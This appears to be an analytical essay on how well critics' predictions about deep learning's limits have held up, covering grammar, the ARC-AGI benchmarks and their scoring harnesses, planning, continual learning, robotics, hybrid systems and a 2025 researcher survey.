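- Do networks form abstract representations?
- Do they generalise well enough to justify optimism?
- Can they build causal models that explain what they observe?
- Will the ability to plan emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Can deep learning learn by intervening in the real world, and does it need to?

Optimists and pessimists often cited the same facts and drew opposite conclusions. One optimist thought existing techniques would "certainly work" with as much computation as evolution used, which is compatible with a pessimist's view that nobody could afford that much computation.

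Some of the 40 limitations quickly became outdated, including an insufficient ability to build and take apart sentences according to grammatical rules. OpenAI released GPT-3 within months of the last interviews, and commenters on the forum LessWrong soon listed the limitations they considered obsolete. They still disagreed about generalisation and how much data networks need, which are also Sutskever's complaints.

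### Language

Marcus said in 2015 that feature hierarchies were a poor fit for language, and he developed the point in 2018. In the sentence "The dog that chased the cats sleeps", the word next to "sleeps" is "cats", but the dog is the one sleeping. A system has to represent the relative clause as a unit inside the larger sentence, and Marcus thought that networks had only flat lists of features for doing this.

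In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning tested whether BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, represents the structure of sentences. Linguists draw this structure as a tree that links the words. In the tree for "The dog that chased the cats sleeps", "dog" is one step from "sleeps", while "cats" is three steps away, by way of "chased" and "dog". Hewitt and Manning found that a linear transformation could turn BERT's features into points whose distances closely matched the number of steps between words in the tree. BERT had learned these features without being given any trees.

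So the prediction that deep learning would struggle with grammar was wrong, though Marcus had a point about the networks of 2015. Progress came with the transformer in 2017, whose attention mechanism can connect "dog" directly to "sleeps" whatever lies between them. The transformer was a new architecture but still deep learning, so its success supports the critics who wanted different networks.

Marcus now focuses on whether models' statements are true, rather than on their grammar. He argues that a model trained to write plausible text has no reliable record of facts to check that text against. Developers have reduced this problem by letting models search the web and run programs, but they haven't eliminated it.

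### Abstraction, and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet, himself one of the critics, designed the most thorough test of their claims. In 2019, he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and released a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to do so. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with red. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help.

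*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced the third version of the benchmark, also describes the history of the first two. A program search built from hand-written operations won the first competition in 2020 with a score of about 20%. For the next three years, the leading entries used much the same method, while LLMs did badly. These results favored Chollet's view.

Deep networks caught up in 2024. A leading competition entry scored 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on the examples in each new puzzle before answering. In December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation, although OpenAI had trained it on part of the public puzzle set. Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance, and suggested that o3 was doing a kind of program search, with chains of thought in place of code. If so,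 he was right about the need for search, but the network had learned to do it without the hand-written operations.

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules. A typical puzzle takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. When the benchmark launched in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that LLMs without reasoning scored 0% and reasoning models scored in single digits. ARC Prize presented the puzzles as evidence of gaps that "scaling up" would not close. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77.1%. The best competition entry, which had to run on limited hardware, scored 24%.

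According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the top systems in the 2025 competition generated candidate solutions, tested them and refined them in a loop. Scaling alone, meaning more text and more parameters, didn't solve these puzzles, but reasoning training and refinement did. This supports Chollet's case against the strongest form of the scaling claim, but not a case against deep learning.

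The scores may also overstate progress. The designers of ARC-AGI believe that frontier models were trained, deliberately or not, on many similar puzzles. They noticed that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although their instructions never mentioned it. A developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions. After millions of these, the test puzzles may closely resemble ones the model has trained on.

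### The third version

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers wanted to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had predicted that such games would require new AI capabilities. The games do not test vision, since models receive each frame as text and nothing changes until the player moves.

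The score depends on how many actions a player takes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI's actions)²

An AI that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 50 gets 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5, so an AI that finishes only the first three levels, at half the human efficiency, scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% ÷ 15, or 10%. An AI that completed only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%.

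In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this only means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), however, estimates that an average person would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

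Chollet said at the time that a rapid rise in the scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise took less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results from September 2026 for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
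|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and it lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compact the history when it gets too long. Its runs also cost less at every level of effort, about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

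OpenAI had already shown how much the harness affects scores. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With both problems fixed, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. The lower score doesn't show that the model couldn't plan, since a person who could plan would also play chess badly if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

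The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore measures memory more than reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games, as many reports did, because Sol's figure came from the standard harness. In that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

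The higher score, 99.9%, is still a fair measure of what Astra can do as people would actually use it, because OpenAI's memory features contain no strategies for these games and its products use the same features for ordinary work. Some harnesses, by contrast, contain human solutions. With one that researchers had tailored to a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. For comparing companies, 62.7% is the better figure. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra can't yet do reliably.

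Neither score shows that Astra is an AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is. The games are small and predictable, with a definite way to win, and developers had months to train models on similar ones. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which limits the benefit of such training but can't eliminate it. Even so, results on the critics' own test now count against their claims. The April 2026 revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, in a passage about innovation that changes whole fields, called highly efficient adaptation by machines "still well outside our reach". By September, a machine had passed the human baseline on the paper's own measure of adaptation.

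### Planning

Some of Cremer's pessimists doubted that deep networks would learn to plan, and in 2024 they had good evidence. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, but fewer than 5% when the researchers replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones and left the logic unchanged. It had apparently relied more on familiar wording than on the structure of the problem.

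OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, then solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of problems that needed 20 or more steps. A conventional planning program solves all the ordinary problems in a fraction of a second, so Kambhampati argues that LLMs should propose plans and conventional programs should check them.

Planning in ARC-AGI-3 is harder in one respect, because the player has to discover the rules first. Astra's results there suggest there is now little doubt that planning emerges for short, well-defined tasks. Neither Blocksworld nor these games test reliability over weeks of loosely defined work.

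### Learning from few examples

"Sample efficiency" covers two different abilities, and deep networks have improved at only one of them. A trained model can now learn a new game from very little experience. With OpenAI's harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than ARC Prize's human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it excludes those who didn't finish. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

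Astra's run at high effort cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

The other ability is learning from scratch, where LLMs remain far behind children. If Sutskever is right about mathematics and programming, evolution can't fully explain the gap. The critics have been right about this since 2018, and developers have mostly worked around the problem by finding more data.

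The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and receive exact feedback, while people can reason well even outside the fields they know. The contrast seems too sharp, since people also reason much better about familiar subjects. But it fits the record, in which models have advanced fastest in mathematics and programming.

### Learning after deployment

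A person is usually more useful after six months in a job, but a deployed LLM's weights normally don't change. Sutskever told Patel that a human being isn't an AGI in the usual sense of a finished mind that can already do everything, because people depend so heavily on learning as they go. He would rather build something like a very able 15-year-old who can learn any job.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that continual learning can be a property of a system, even if the LLM inside it doesn't change. A model can save notes and programs and read them again later. Astra's behaviour in the games supports this. In a test with a sandbox for running code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added others for combat and moving guards, and used another to check its predictions against what the game did. A system built on an LLM therefore made real predictions about what would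 happen and adjusted when it was surprised, both of which Sutton had said LLMs don't do.

Notes help with facts and procedures, but less with skills that nobody can put into words, such as recognising a faulty part by its sound. They also take up space in the model's context, and someone has to decide what to keep.

Changing the weights would avoid those limits, but training a network on new material often overwrites what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a language model write its own training material from a passage and then train on it. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without access to the text, rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, but as it took in more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with the resetting method that he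 and his colleagues published in 2024. No one has yet demonstrated this in a leading LLM. Test-time training on ARC puzzles avoids the problem by discarding the changes after each puzzle.

This has probably held up best of the critics' claims about missing abilities. But it is a criticism of how developers use deep networks, and every serious remedy so far keeps the networks.

### Physical skill

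LeCun often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no robot can learn to clear a dinner table as readily as a child. Robots have improved since he began saying this, mainly through deep learning. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported a robot model called π*0.6 that improves through practice and human corrections. It can fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, and practice more than doubled its output on some of the hardest tasks. The model combines learning from experience, which Sutton recommends, with a pretrained network of the kind he distrusts.

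PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive outside a laboratory, but it means 40 failures per thousand parts, and a production line is far more predictable than a home. The espresso robot used a professional machine it had practised on, whereas Wozniak's coffee test requires an unfamiliar kitchen.

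Sutskever thinks robots can become dexterous with enough simulated practice but can't yet pick up a new skill quickly in the real world, as people do. The evidence so far supports this view, but it doesn't show whether robots need a world model, better hardware or just more data. Lack of data could be the problem because robots have nothing comparable to the internet's supply of text.

### Who gets the credit for hybrids?

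Many of the most impressive systems combine a neural network with hand-written components, and both critics and defenders of deep learning cite them as support. The best way to judge these claims is to remove one part and test how well the system works without it.

Search mattered a great deal in AlphaGo. DeepMind tested the network from a later version, AlphaGo Zero, without the tree search, and its Elo rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search. Taken literally, that 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. The network alone was still a strong player, close to the program that beat the European champion in 2015, but Marcus can fairly say that the hand-written search made the system superhuman.

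Mathematics is a better case for the optimists. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. A network proposed steps, a search explored them and Lean checked them. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days. With a fourth problem solved by a separate geometry system, DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad and reached the gold standard, writing ordinary prose within the time limit for human contestants. The symbolic checker had turned out to be dispensable, at least for problems of this difficulty. (Developers may still have used checkers during training.)

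Marcus argued in 2025 that LLMs which write and run code had vindicated hybrid AI. A Python interpreter is a symbolic system, and a model does long multiplication more reliably with one. But he had expected researchers to design the symbolic machinery for reasoning, and they gave these LLMs only a general-purpose interpreter. The network writes the programs and controls when they run. In the standard harness, where it had no interpreter, Astra also invented a compact algebraic notation for tracking objects and plans.

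The critics were right that symbols are useful, but mostly wrong about where they would have to come from. Under the narrow definition of deep learning, a model with a code interpreter is still a hybrid. But that label is not very informative if the hand-written part is something that any programmer also uses.

### What researchers believe

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. When asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

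The question behind this figure was about scaling, though people often cite the result as a verdict against deep learning. LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton could all have answered "very unlikely" without giving up on deep networks. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time, and reasoning models had only just appeared when the survey came out. Someone who answered with GPT-4 in mind was judging a different method from the one that produced Astra. Respondents chose to take part, and academics may be more sceptical than the company researchers who train the largest models, though academics also have less financial stake in the answer.

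The survey also predates nearly all the results that count against the critics' claims. Researchers more often survey AI experts about when AGI will arrive than about what will produce it, and we can infer little about the method from a date. A useful new survey would include separate questions about LLMs, other deep networks, hybrids and methods without deep learning, since the critics disagree with one another about these options.
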